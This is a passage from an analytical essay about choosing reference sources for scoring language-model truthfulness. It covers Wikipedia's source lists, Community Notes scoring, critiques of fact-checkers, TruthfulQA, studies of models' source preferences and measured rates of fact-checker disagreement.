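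Overturning a listed judgement is hard, though. Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide warns editors that challenging a source on the perennial list is much less likely to produce a new consensus than challenging one backed by a single discussion. This makes sense for judgements that many people took part in, but an editor complained on the perennial sources talk page that some entries rest on discussions with only a few participants, and that some sources have not been discussed for five or even ten years. The list could therefore protect weak judgements along with strong ones, which is the kind of hardening that Evans and colleagues feared.

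Ratings of whole outlets also fit individual articles badly. While Wikipedia editors were debating whether to reverse their deprecation of the political magazine *CounterPunch*, someone on the site's reliable sources noticeboard raised the case of the article on the scholar Edward Said, which cited a *CounterPunch* piece by David Price about the FBI's surveillance of Said. Price is an anthropology professor who had written an academic book on the FBI's surveillance of activist anthropologists, so the magazine's rating was a poor guide to the reliability of his piece.

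The introduction to *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* says the list summarizes repeated discussions and is neither a policy nor a complete list of good and bad sources. An evaluator who uses the list should not count a source's absence from it against that source.

### How Community Notes selects notes

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, relies on ratings and a formula where Wikipedia relies on debate. An enrolled user writes a short note about a post, labels the post "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and links to sources. Other users rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0, as *Community Notes by X* explains. *Understanding Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the system, gives the formula that predicts user u's rating of note n:

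r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generously the user tends to rate. The terms f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, so their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The system decides whether to show the note using i_n, the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint.

In this invented and simplified example, μ is 0.4, the ten raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are +1 or −1.

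| | Eight raters at +1 | Two raters at −1 | Average rating | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Note A** | All rate it 1 | Both rate it 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **Note B** | Four rate it 1, four rate it 0.5 | One rates it 1, one rates it 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Note A has the higher average, but the formula attributes much of its support to the raters' shared viewpoint. Note B appeals equally to both groups and gets a much higher score. Raters don't have to declare a political position, because the system estimates their viewpoints from past ratings. Meta's version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads also considers how contributors have rated notes before, according to Meta's *Community Notes*.

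An evaluator could apply the same rule to designated sources by asking people with opposing views to rate outlets and accepting only those that both groups rate highly. The list would be hard to dismiss as the work of one political side. But the two groups could share a mistaken belief, and on some topics they might not agree on any source.

In a comment to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), the research organisation ISD argued that requiring consensus may leave Community Notes unable to deal with controversial posts, while showing notes more often could erode trust in the system. ISD also found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. The delay matters less for testing models than for warning readers, but the lack of coverage on controversial claims is serious, because those are the claims for which evaluators most need designated sources.

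### Who writes the rules and who takes part

Even an open procedure needs someone to write its rules, and one rule can matter more than thousands of votes. X never displays contributors' notes that confirm a post, however highly people rate them. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify in early 2026. Only 3.3% carried a displayed note. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts, and X's rule kept all of them from being displayed.

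If an evaluator used the displayed notes as the standard, every post in the test would be labelled misleading. A model that called everything misleading would get a perfect score, and balanced accuracy could not be calculated because the test would contain no true claims. Fact-checkers can publish "true" verdicts, although they publish few.

Somebody also decides who can take part. X has required contributors to have a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent violations of its rules, and to rate notes before writing any. Wikipedia is more open, but critics complain that nobody knows who its editors are or who vets them. Its language editions also differ in the sources they use. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, some of which the English edition has deprecated. Persian-speaking editors may have fewer alternatives, but the contrast suggests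 that the list of accepted sources depends on the participants as well as the procedure.

Participants can also organise to influence the outcome. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note refuting its claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had reached "helpful" status in about three hours and lost it about a day later, though the timing does not prove that the appeal worked. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

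An honest consensus can also be wrong. Evans and colleagues give the example of a public health agency that wanted an AI system to tell people in mid-2020 that Covid-19 was airborne. The WHO had not yet fully accepted this, and an open procedure held at the time might well have marked the claim as false.

Supporters of open procedures can reply that every way of choosing sources has these problems, and that openness makes them easier to see, appeal against and correct. There is good evidence that it makes them easier to see. By October 2026, X had published more than 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings, including notes it never displays. Wack and Warren could measure the effect of X's rule only because this data was public. If an evaluator picked a list of sources privately, outsiders would have nothing comparable to examine.

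Whether participants can appeal decisions and correct errors depends on who controls the rules. Wikipedia's editors reopened the case of 112 Ukraine themselves and changed the rating. Contributors to Community Notes influence which notes X displays by rating them, but they cannot change the rule that excludes confirming notes. According to its documentation, X plans to let confirming notes earn "helpful" status, but it had not done so by October 2026. A procedure can therefore be transparent without giving participants any power to correct its rules.

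Corrections also make scores harder to compare over time. Wikipedia's editors rated Fox News generally reliable in 2010, withdrew that rating for science and politics in 2020, and by 2024 considered it generally unreliable on both. A model's fidelity score could rise or fall after such a change even if its answers stayed the same. Evaluators should record which version of the list they used, as with the IFCN's list, and rescore older models whenever the list changes.

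## The case for judging claims without approved sources

Supporters of the third position would judge each claim on the evidence for and against it, without a list of approved sources. Evaluators could still read a fact-check or a WHO report, and would often have to, but they would treat it as evidence that better evidence could outweigh. In FactCheckQA, a claim counts as false because a certified publisher rated it false. Under this approach, the label would depend on the evidence in the publisher's article and would change if that evidence turned out to be bad.

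Judging each claim directly suits cases like the *CounterPunch* article, where the magazine's rating was a poor guide to an expert's piece. But it takes far more work, because somebody has to examine every claim. Supporters reply that a list of approved sources also requires judgement, and only hides where that judgement is made.

### The regress

A sceptic might ask why Full Fact's verdicts should be the standard. The evaluator can answer that the IFCN certified Full Fact, but the sceptic can then ask who certified the IFCN. This chain of certifiers could go on forever or circle back on itself, as it partly does when fact-checkers sit on the board that approves fact-checkers. Otherwise, it ends with a body that somebody simply decided to trust. For FactCheckQA, Google's researchers made that decision when they accepted the IFCN's code as good enough.

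Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argue in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that researchers in their own field often rely on fact-checkers or "the scientific consensus" to decide what is false. These researchers still have to judge which fact-checkers to trust and what counts as a consensus. If they judge badly, a finding that some trait predicts belief in misinformation may only mean that it predicts belief in ideas the researchers dislike. Truthfulness scores have the same weakness, since a high score may only mean that a model shares the evaluator's preferences among publishers.

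At least some claims have to be judged directly. An evaluator could try to end the regress of justifying each source by another by trusting publishers that have usually been right, but somebody has to establish that they were right without taking their word for it.

This is the strongest argument for the third position, though it does not show that an evaluator must judge every claim directly. People check a thermometer against melting ice and boiling water, then rely on it for the temperatures in between. An evaluator could similarly test publishers on claims with known answers and trust them on the rest. But claims with known answers are mostly easy, and a publisher that reports election results accurately may still be wrong about the origin of a virus.

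Uscinski and his co-authors doubt that researchers can reliably judge claims one by one, so they do not recommend it. They suggest more modest labels, such as "disputed by fact-checkers" instead of "false". For language models, this would mean reporting scores as "agreement with IFCN signatories" instead of "truthfulness".

### The dispute over fact-checkers' methods

The critique goes back to *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013), which objects to how fact-checkers reach their verdicts. One complaint is that they treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact. For example, the invented claim "The governor raised taxes and drove 10,000 jobs out of the state" combines a matter of public record, a number and a theory about cause and effect, and one verdict has to cover all three. Another complaint is that fact-checkers rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate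 before the events have happened.

Uscinski and Butler thought both habits came from mistakenly assuming that facts are unambiguous and that people cannot genuinely disagree about them. A fact-checker who assumes this will see a politician's different reading of the evidence as a lie.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics had done what they accused fact-checkers of doing. Amazeen argued that they picked their examples selectively, partly from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and generalised from them without measuring how common the problems were. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers agreed with one another at a high rate. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), the study used political ads from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns that Amazeen had gathered by hand.

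The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* compares how FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker rated claims in ads from the 2008 and 2012 elections. It covers claims that at least two of them had examined, 53 in 2008 and 97 in 2012. Agreement ranged from 95% to 100%, depending on which checkers were involved. The 2012 percentages imply about two disagreements in 97 claims.

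These figures are less impressive than they look. According to Poynter (2017), Amazeen's study treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same, so "mostly true" and "false" would have counted as agreement. This was reasonable because the checkers' scales did not correspond consistently, but it means the study tested only whether checkers agreed that something was wrong. Checkers could also agree often by chance. If two checkers each found fault with 95% of the same claims, they would agree on about 90% even if they chose which ones to fault at random.

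Uscinski's (2015) rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, argued that shared political bias could explain the agreement among fact-checkers as easily as shared access to the truth. The argument is logically right, but it gives no evidence that bias was the cause. Agreement does at least rule out one kind of failure, because when two checkers give contradictory verdicts on the same claim, one of them must be wrong.

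An evaluator can keep using fact-checkers and fix some of the problems by splitting compound claims and removing predictions. The Google team's filters probably let some predictions through, since "Inflation will fall next year" is a full sentence in the indicative mood. The complaint that informed people interpret facts differently is harder to answer. It also counts against the third position, because an evaluator who weighs the evidence without approved sources has to interpret it too.

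### TruthfulQA and literal truth

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tried to score models against the truth itself. They counted a claim as true only if it described "the literal truth about the real world". They counted a claim that holds only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", as false.

The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wanted questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, since a model trained on human writing might repeat the mistake. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The researchers tried a first batch of questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what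 they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect score. Lin and her co-authors therefore also measured whether answers were informative. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The person who took the test for comparison scored 94% and 87%. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, which fitted the theory that larger models had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly.

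The researchers, rather than any publisher, had standing authority over these scores. They wrote the questions and the true and false reference answers, and they judged the models' replies. They then trained another model, GPT-judge, to imitate their judgements, and it matched them 90% to 96% of the time on models it had not seen in training. Anyone who used GPT-judge was in effect applying the researchers' judgement.

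Lin and colleagues also relied on sources. They gave each question a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page, and they compare their standard of truth to those of Wikipedia and scientific articles. This is still different from designating Wikipedia as the reference, because a reader who finds a mistake on the cited page can argue that the answer is wrong, whereas a model scored on fidelity to Wikipedia would lose marks for avoiding the mistake. But the researchers had to decide which pages were good enough to cite, and Wikipedia's editors had already decided which sources its pages could use.

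The researchers asked two outsiders to check their work. One saw 100 questions, each with a true and a false answer, and disagreed with the researchers about which was which on 7% of them. The other answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and the researchers marked 6% of the answers false. The 6% figure serves as both the human error rate and an estimate of how often an outsider would dispute the labels, but any answer wrongly marked false is an error in the test rather than a human error. The researchers suspected that the outsiders had made some of the mistakes. The gaps between the 2021 models were mostly too large for the disputed labels to matter, but such labels would matter in a comparison of two models that both scored above 90%.

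### Trust based on later vindication

In *Trust via Reputation of Conviction*, Iyengar (2026) proposes that sources should earn trust through their record on individual claims. The central quantity is *conviction*, the probability that a source's stance matches the consensus independent reviewers reach after seeing both the original claim and the source's own account of it. For example, a mathematician who publishes a surprising proof has high conviction if others check and accept the proof.

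Iyengar considers two alternatives. Scoring sources on whether they match the existing consensus would penalize anyone who discovers that the consensus is wrong. Scoring them on whether reviewers agree after seeing only the source's account could reward a source whose view of the evidence is consistently skewed. Conviction is also more practical, because checking a source's argument usually takes less work than investigating the claim from scratch.

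Some claims count more than others towards a source's reputation. If p is the probability that the consensus calls a claim true, its certainty is 1 − H(p), where H is binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. A claim's weight is its certainty before the source spoke multiplied by its certainty afterwards:

reputation = average of (2C − 1) × w_before × w_after

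Here C stands for conviction, so a source gains the full weight of each claim if it is always vindicated and loses that weight if it is always contradicted. The claims in this table are invented.

| | p before | p after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settled claim** | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| **Unpopular claim that wins acceptance** | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| **Evenly disputed claim that wins acceptance** | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 |
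| **Evenly disputed claim that stays disputed** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The second row shows the appeal of the proposal. A source that said early in 2020 that Covid-19 was airborne could gain credit once others accepted it, while a fidelity score based on the WHO's position at the time would have counted against it. One problem, shown in the third row, is that the formula, taken literally, gives no credit for being right about an evenly disputed claim, even after the dispute is over. Iyengar mentions a version that keeps updating the starting certainty as reviews accumulate, which might help. But claims that stay disputed, such as the lab leak, would still count for almost nothing, and the Google team built its test to cover those claims.

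The regress also returns, because somebody has to decide who counts as an independent reviewer. Iyengar suggests, as one option, weighting reviewers by their own reputations, but those depend on earlier consensuses, so a group that started with a shared mistake could keep confirming it. Iyengar accepts that consensus can differ from the truth when everyone's means of observation share a bias. The proposal still relies on independent third parties to certify AI systems before release, followed by continuous checks on what the systems say in use. The paper presents a mathematical framework without experiments, so it is unknown how well such a record would predict a source's accuracy.

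### The free-speech objection

Some opponents of approved sources worry more about state power than about error. In July 2023, New York University's Information Law Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, hosted a meeting of 27 scholars and digital-rights advocates on regulating language models. In *Regulating Large Language Models*, Friedl and Nicholas (2024) report the view that rules dictating standards or sources for identifying misinformation would probably face serious challenges under the First Amendment, which protects speech from the US government, and under similar protections elsewhere.

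Participants generally preferred rules for specific sectors and risks over a broad duty of truthfulness. One argued that companies already have a commercial reason to make models more truthful, because business customers will pay for it. The group also discussed systems that would let users report false answers. A provider would have to show that it had a reasonable way of handling the most serious or common complaints, but would not have to act on every complaint, partly because some questions have no objective answer.

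This is a good argument against a law that names approved sources, and it raises a problem for the legal duty that Wachter and her co-authors propose. It has little force against Google's researchers, who chose a list for their own test and compelled nobody to use it. It also doesn't favour judging claims one by one if the government is the judge. An official who rules on individual statements seems at least as threatening to free speech as one who publishes a list, and could be captured just as easily.

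### Models' own preferences among sources

The best reply to the third position is that sources still get ranked without an approved list. A few people can examine 817 questions, but a collection like FactCheckQA has more than 20,000 claims, so evaluators will probably give much of the work to language models that search the web and weigh what they find. When documents conflict, the models' training affects which ones their answers follow. Researchers call this measurable tilt a source preference.

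Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured source preference in 13 models with publicly available weights, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They used fictional people, places and organisations so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. Each of the 7,440 test pairs was two equally plausible tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each version, first without sources and then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or named person, and used the change in probability to measure the preference. They ran every pair in both orders because models can favour whichever table comes first.

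All 13 models favoured sourced information over unsourced information. Overall, they favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. When the researchers added the correct answer, "Can't be answered", as an option, eight models gave it an average probability below 10% even when neither table had a source.

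It is sensible to trust a civil registry over an anonymous account about a date of birth, but repetition easily reversed the models' preference for official sources. When two social media users contradicted a government agency in separate tables, every model switched to the users' version. A second source could have justified the switch, so the researchers tried two variations. When they put both users' names on a single table, the models stayed with the government's version. When they showed one user's table twice, the models switched again, although no new source had been added. The average shift was 30 percentage points for the repeated table and only 6 for the two names on one table. The models were responding to the repetition, so anyone could try to influence them by posting the same claim many times.

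Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) tested how 12 models from six providers rate real outlets, academic journals and online shops. They asked each model directly which sources it rated higher. They also tested the models indirectly, by attaching different sources to two articles with the same meaning and asking which article was better. If a model keeps choosing the article labelled with one outlet, whichever article comes first, the label must be the reason.

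The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and where preferences were strong, different models ranked the sources similarly. Khan and his co-authors suggest that overlapping training data may explain the similarity. An evaluator therefore gains less than expected from having several models vote on a claim, because their agreement could reflect a shared bias, as Uscinski said of fact-checkers.

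The preferences also depended on context, often sensibly. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health, but 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. Other differences were harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but 53% of the time when it was identified by its X handle.

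Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to find out. In Khan's study, the match between stated and observed rankings varied widely. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, appeared to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between articles. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and observed preferences in 195 combinations of models and sources. The stated preference was in the same direction as the observed one but stronger in 139 combinations, and in the opposite direction in 38.

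Khan's team also tested the models on news coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the labels noticeably changed which articles they chose. Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. Choosing an article differs from judging whether a claim is true, so the result does not show that these models would misjudge facts to the same extent. Both studies also used models much weaker than the best of 2026, and Schuster's team did not let its models reason step by step.

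Supporters of the third position could answer that evaluators should hide the source labels so that models judge only the content. This would remove the direct effect of a famous name, but Schuster's team found that repetition had an even stronger effect when neither version had a source. Hiding labels would also discard useful evidence. Much of what we know about the early cases in Wuhan comes from reports, and their value depends partly on who made them and what those people were able to see.

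Training can reduce the effect of repetition. Schuster's team trained a small Gemma model to give the same answers with and without repeated tables, and also instructed it to consider credibility. In the test with the largest improvement, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original source preference. The method preserves whatever ranking of sources the model started with. The team does not say which ranking would be right, and notes that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people with little power are sometimes more credible than the official account. A developer who wanted a different ranking would have to choose one, and would then be a certifier.

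## How often fact-checkers disagree

An evaluator who scores a model against one fact-checker's verdicts must assume that another fact-checker would have reached the same ones. Researchers have tested this several times and reported headline agreement rates from under 50% to almost 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they counted as a disagreement.

Suppose a senator says unemployment has halved, when it has fallen by 40%. If one fact-checker checks the claim and another ignores it, they disagree over selection. If both check it and one calls it "half true" while the other calls it "mostly false", they disagree over severity. If one calls it true, because unemployment did fall sharply, and the other calls it false, they contradict each other. A contradiction is the most serious problem for an evaluator, because the same answer from a model would be right by one verdict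 and wrong by the other.

### Which claims get checked

In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Both outlets were following the same candidates in the 2016 presidential election, so they could have picked the same statements. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) later reused Lim's data in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* and reported 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*. Two people compared the titles by hand and found 77 claims that both outlets had checked, which is 24% of the *Post*'s fact-checks but less than 7% of PolitiFact's. Lim puts the overlap at one in ten, apparently counting each shared claim once for each outlet (154 of 1,503).

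Other pairs overlap about as little. Lee and colleagues compared PolitiFact with the rumour-checking site Snopes and found a match for only 749 of Snopes's 11,639 claims, or 6.4%. The British company Logically, which uses both people and AI, shared 9.6% of its American claims with PolitiFact. The fact-checkers at the Australian Associated Press shared less than 1% with either American site, mainly because they cover another country.

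*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected 118,112 claims from the websites of 39 certified organisations that publish in English. More than one organisation had checked only 2,977 of the distinct claims, or 2.6%. A program matched the claims by meaning, using a threshold strict enough that 95% of the matches in a hand-labelled sample were correct. Nobody checked the final matches by hand, and a strict threshold misses some reworded claims, so the real overlap could well be higher. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Quelle and others, which found that across 95 languages, fact-checkers had examined about 10% of claims more than once.

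Overlap can be low even between fact-checkers who agree about what matters, because politicians make far more checkable statements than anyone can investigate. A better test of how outlets choose statements needs an outlet that tries to check everything. The *Post* came close during Donald Trump's first term as president, when it compiled a database of 30,573 of his false or misleading statements.

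In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) searched the *Washington Post*'s database for 513 of Trump's statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse. They could not find 116 of them (22.6%). They call this selection disagreement, but the database held only statements that the *Post* had given two or more Pinocchios. The *Post* may have overlooked a missing statement, or it may have checked the statement and found it true or only slightly misleading. About 35% of the "half true" statements were missing, compared with about 20% of those that PolitiFact had rated more harshly, so some of the 22.6% is probably disagreement over severity, and a few cases could be contradictions.

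The overlap was much smaller with outlets that were not trying to be comprehensive. Markowitz and colleagues drew 100 of PolitiFact's Trump statements at random and found that FactCheck.org had checked 21 of them and Snopes eight. They also looked at Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, to see whether the *Post* had treated a Democrat differently. The *Post*'s list included six of PolitiFact's 11 relevant statements, but 11 statements are too few to compare the two presidents.

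The outlets' stated criteria explain some of the differences. PolitiFact asks whether a statement is verifiable, significant, likely to spread and possibly misleading. Snopes mostly follows its readers' interests, which extend well beyond politics, while FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance. These are all reasonable ways to choose claims with limited resources, but they produce different collections. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) in which three American fact-checkers had covered climate change and the national debt, but only PolitiFact had assessed claims about the influence of racism. An evaluator who used only the other two as sources would have had no test questions on that subject, and the score would not have shown the gap.

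### Why "true" verdicts are scarce

Fact-checkers seldom publish the verdict "true", even when they choose different claims. Wack and Warren found that 8% of verdicts in the FACTors collection were "true", or 11% with "mostly true" included. The typical organisation's share was lower, with a median of 1.1% true verdicts among the 26 organisations with at least 500 fact-checks.

The share has also fallen, from 13% of verdicts in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Newer organisations that concentrate on debunking account for only some of the fall, because the share also dropped to 7% among organisations already active by 2018. Altuncu and colleagues had standardised many of the verdicts with a language model that was right about 85% of the time in testing. Wack and Warren recounted using only verdicts whose original wording always mapped to the same category and got 7.6%, so mislabelling is unlikely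 to be the reason.

The exception is Wisconsin Watch, an American local news organisation, where 73.7% of the verdicts were "true". Its fact-checkers answer readers' questions with a yes or a no, so they have no reason to drop a claim that turns out to be correct. According to Markowitz and colleagues, FactCheck.org typically stops working on a claim once it appears to be true, so its staff may confirm many statements without publishing a verdict. True verdicts are therefore scarce partly because fact-checkers drop claims that appear true after starting to investigate them, and the scarcity is very weak evidence of how often public figures tell the truth.

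Some outlets rate a much larger share of claims as true than others do. Lee and colleagues found that 29% of Snopes's verdicts were "true" or "mostly true", compared with 11% of PolitiFact's. An evaluator who switched from PolitiFact to Snopes would therefore get about 2.6 times the proportion of true claims, even if the two outlets agreed on every claim they both checked.

The scarcity also makes agreement harder to study. When two fact-checkers check the same claim, both usually find fault with it, so researchers have learned much more about whether fact-checkers agree that a claim is wrong than about whether they agree that one is right.

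### How severe a falsehood is

Two fact-checkers who examine the same claim usually, but far from always, give it the same rating. PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed on 49 of Lim's 77 shared claims, or 64%. According to *Fact checking*, an archived Wikipedia article, another 22 ratings were close, which leaves six claims on which they were further apart.

Lim's published article gives a kappa of 0.47, which Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, cite as an example of low agreement. By the formula for kappa, the two outlets would have matched on about 31% of the claims by chance: (0.636 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) = 0.31. Their agreement is clearly better than chance but well below what researchers would want from two people coding the same data. A 2017 draft had a slightly higher kappa of 0.52 but a harsher conclusion. Its abstract, reproduced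 in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, describes "little agreement" in the ratings. In the published version, Lim wrote that the outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less in the ambiguous range around "half true" and "mostly false".

The published conclusion is fairer. The usual form of kappa counts a disagreement between "false" and "mostly false" as heavily as one between "false" and "true". If 22 of the 28 disagreements were small, as the Wikipedia article indicates, a kappa of 0.47 overstates how much the two outlets disagreed.

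Markowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in Trump's statements. For the 109 statements that both outlets rated, PolitiFact's ratings and the *Post*'s Pinocchios had a correlation of 0.45. The two agreed almost perfectly on the statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but the number of Pinocchios looked almost random for those it rated "half true". Most of the discrepancies were a single step, and only six were as large as two steps. One of the wider gaps was over Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave the claim four Pinocchios, its usual maximum, but PolitiFact called it half true because Trump had once received an award for donating land in New York State after plans for a golf course fell through.

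A constant difference in strictness would not lower a correlation, so the two outlets must have ranked the statements differently. But the *Post*'s data left out everything below two Pinocchios, and cutting off one end of a scale usually lowers a correlation, so the correlation would probably have been stronger across all statements. Allen and colleagues cite a higher correlation of 0.66 between FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, from Amazeen's 2016 article on the 2008 presidential campaign. Fact-checkers look more consistent when researchers ignore degrees of inaccuracy. Measured that way, agreement on campaign ads was at least 95%.

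In response to Lim's draft, Poynter said that choosing a rating is an editorial method, not a scientific one, and that editors' judgement may shift over time. This is a sensible defence of journalists who want to give readers a quick summary, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator who uses that summary as a label and treats it as a measurement.

Fact-checkers disagree partly because one rating often has to cover several separate issues. A genuine photograph can carry a false caption, and an accurate statement can leave out something that changes its meaning. Rothermel and colleagues address this in VERITAS with four questions, asked in order: whether any picture or video is authentic, whether it appears in its proper context, whether the claim is true, and whether missing context creates a false impression. This should remove disagreements that come only from different rating systems,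 but someone still has to decide how much missing context makes a true statement misleading.

### When one says "true" and another says "false"

Lee and colleagues made the most detailed search for contradictions. Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 matched claims (69.6%) and different ratings to the other 228. Merging "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false" still left 193 disagreements. The researchers then read all 228 pairs and sorted them by cause.

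They attributed 98 disagreements to Snopes having more ratings than PolitiFact. Snopes uses labels such as "miscaptioned", "scam" and "satire" alongside its scale from true to false, while PolitiFact has only a six-point scale. If Snopes labels a photograph "miscaptioned" and PolitiFact rates the story attached to it "false", both have found the same fault.

In 59 cases, the fact-checkers had focused on different parts of the same story. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, and both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim false, but PolitiFact rated it mostly false because a spending bill had increased the budgets for members' offices.

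Another 57 pairs turned out to contain two different claims. For example, Snopes had rated it true that five people died during the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, while PolitiFact had rated it false that only one person died that day. These verdicts are consistent, but the matching program had paired the claims because their wording was similar.

Timing explained 13 more disagreements. In April 2021, for example, Snopes checked a claim that the rapper DMX had received a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack and rated it "unproven." PolitiFact rated it false three days later.

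The one remaining case was a contradiction. In 2014, the politician Ben Carson wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. The fact-checkers examined a later claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. They agreed about what Carson had written but disagreed about whom he meant by "anyone". Snopes took the word to refer to immigrants and rated the claim mostly true. PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated the claim mostly false.

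Explaining away 227 of 228 disagreements after seeing the results may seem suspicious, and some of the adjustments are easier to defend than others. This table shows the rate of disagreement as the adjustments are added one at a time, starting with the most defensible.

| Adjustment | Disagreements left | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228 of 749 | 30.4% |
| Remove pairs that were different claims | 171 of 692 | 24.7% |
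| Also accept differences in rating systems | 73 of 692 | 10.5% |
| Also accept differences in timing | 60 of 692 | 8.7% |
| Also accept differences in focus | 1 of 692 | 0.1% |

Removing pairs that address different claims is clearly right. Not counting differences in rating systems as disagreements is reasonable if the question is whether the fact-checkers contradicted each other, but an evaluator who sorts verdicts by keyword might still put "miscaptioned" and "false" in different categories. The same is true of "unproven" and "false", whatever the reason for the delay.

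Differences in focus are the hardest to dismiss. Somebody has to decide whether bigger office budgets make a false claim about salaries slightly less false, and Uscinski and Butler criticised fact-checkers for treating such judgements as matters of fact. It seems fair not to call these 59 cases contradictions, but unfair to count them as agreement about how false the claims were.

The researchers also hand-checked only the pairs that disagreed, so any false matches among the agreements stayed in the count. When they tested the matching program on Lim's data, a quarter of its matches were wrong. If it did equally badly here, about 187 of the 749 pairs were false matches. The researchers found 57 of these among the disagreements, so roughly 130 more would remain among the 521 agreements. Removing all 187 would leave 391 agreements in 562 genuine matches, or 70%, almost exactly the original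 figure. Removing only the 57 raises agreement to 75%, which would slightly overstate how often the fact-checkers agree. The unchecked pairs cannot contain any contradictions, though, because their ratings were identical.

Markowitz and colleagues also report near-total agreement on whether statements were false, but much of that agreement resulted from how the *Post* selected statements. Its database included only statements it considered false or misleading, so any statement that PolitiFact had faulted automatically counted as agreement if the researchers found it there. Their test of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true was more informative. Only one appeared in the *Post*'s database, though the researchers searched for exact wording and could have missed a statement that the *Post* had transcribed differently. They also found no contradictions among the statements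 that Snopes or FactCheck.org had checked as well as PolitiFact.

The four researchers also investigated ten of the shared statements themselves, without consulting any published fact-checks. They all agreed on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher leaned towards "false" but thought the evidence too ambiguous to say so. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the fact-checkers' agreement on clear cases reflects the evidence and not just a shared outlook.

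Chance cannot explain why contradictions are so rare. If two fact-checkers each called 10% of their shared claims true and picked those claims at random, they would contradict each other on 18% of the shared claims. But fact-checkers do not always work independently. PolitiFact cited Snopes's article in its own piece on DMX, and an organisation that knows a competitor's conclusion can recheck the evidence or drop the story before publishing a conflicting verdict. Published fact-checks may therefore contain fewer contradictions than the same journalists would have produced if they had worked independently.

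### Giving fact-checkers the same articles

Researchers can get closer to comparing independent judgements by choosing the material themselves. Allen and colleagues hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers and gave them the same 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles from a pool weighted towards civic and health topics, widely shared posts and content that its systems had flagged as likely to be misleading. The fact-checkers researched each article online and rated its central claim as true, misleading or false, or said they were not sure. They first discussed their disagreements on a trial batch of 20, which satisfied the researchers that the differences were reasoned and not careless. After that, they worked alone.

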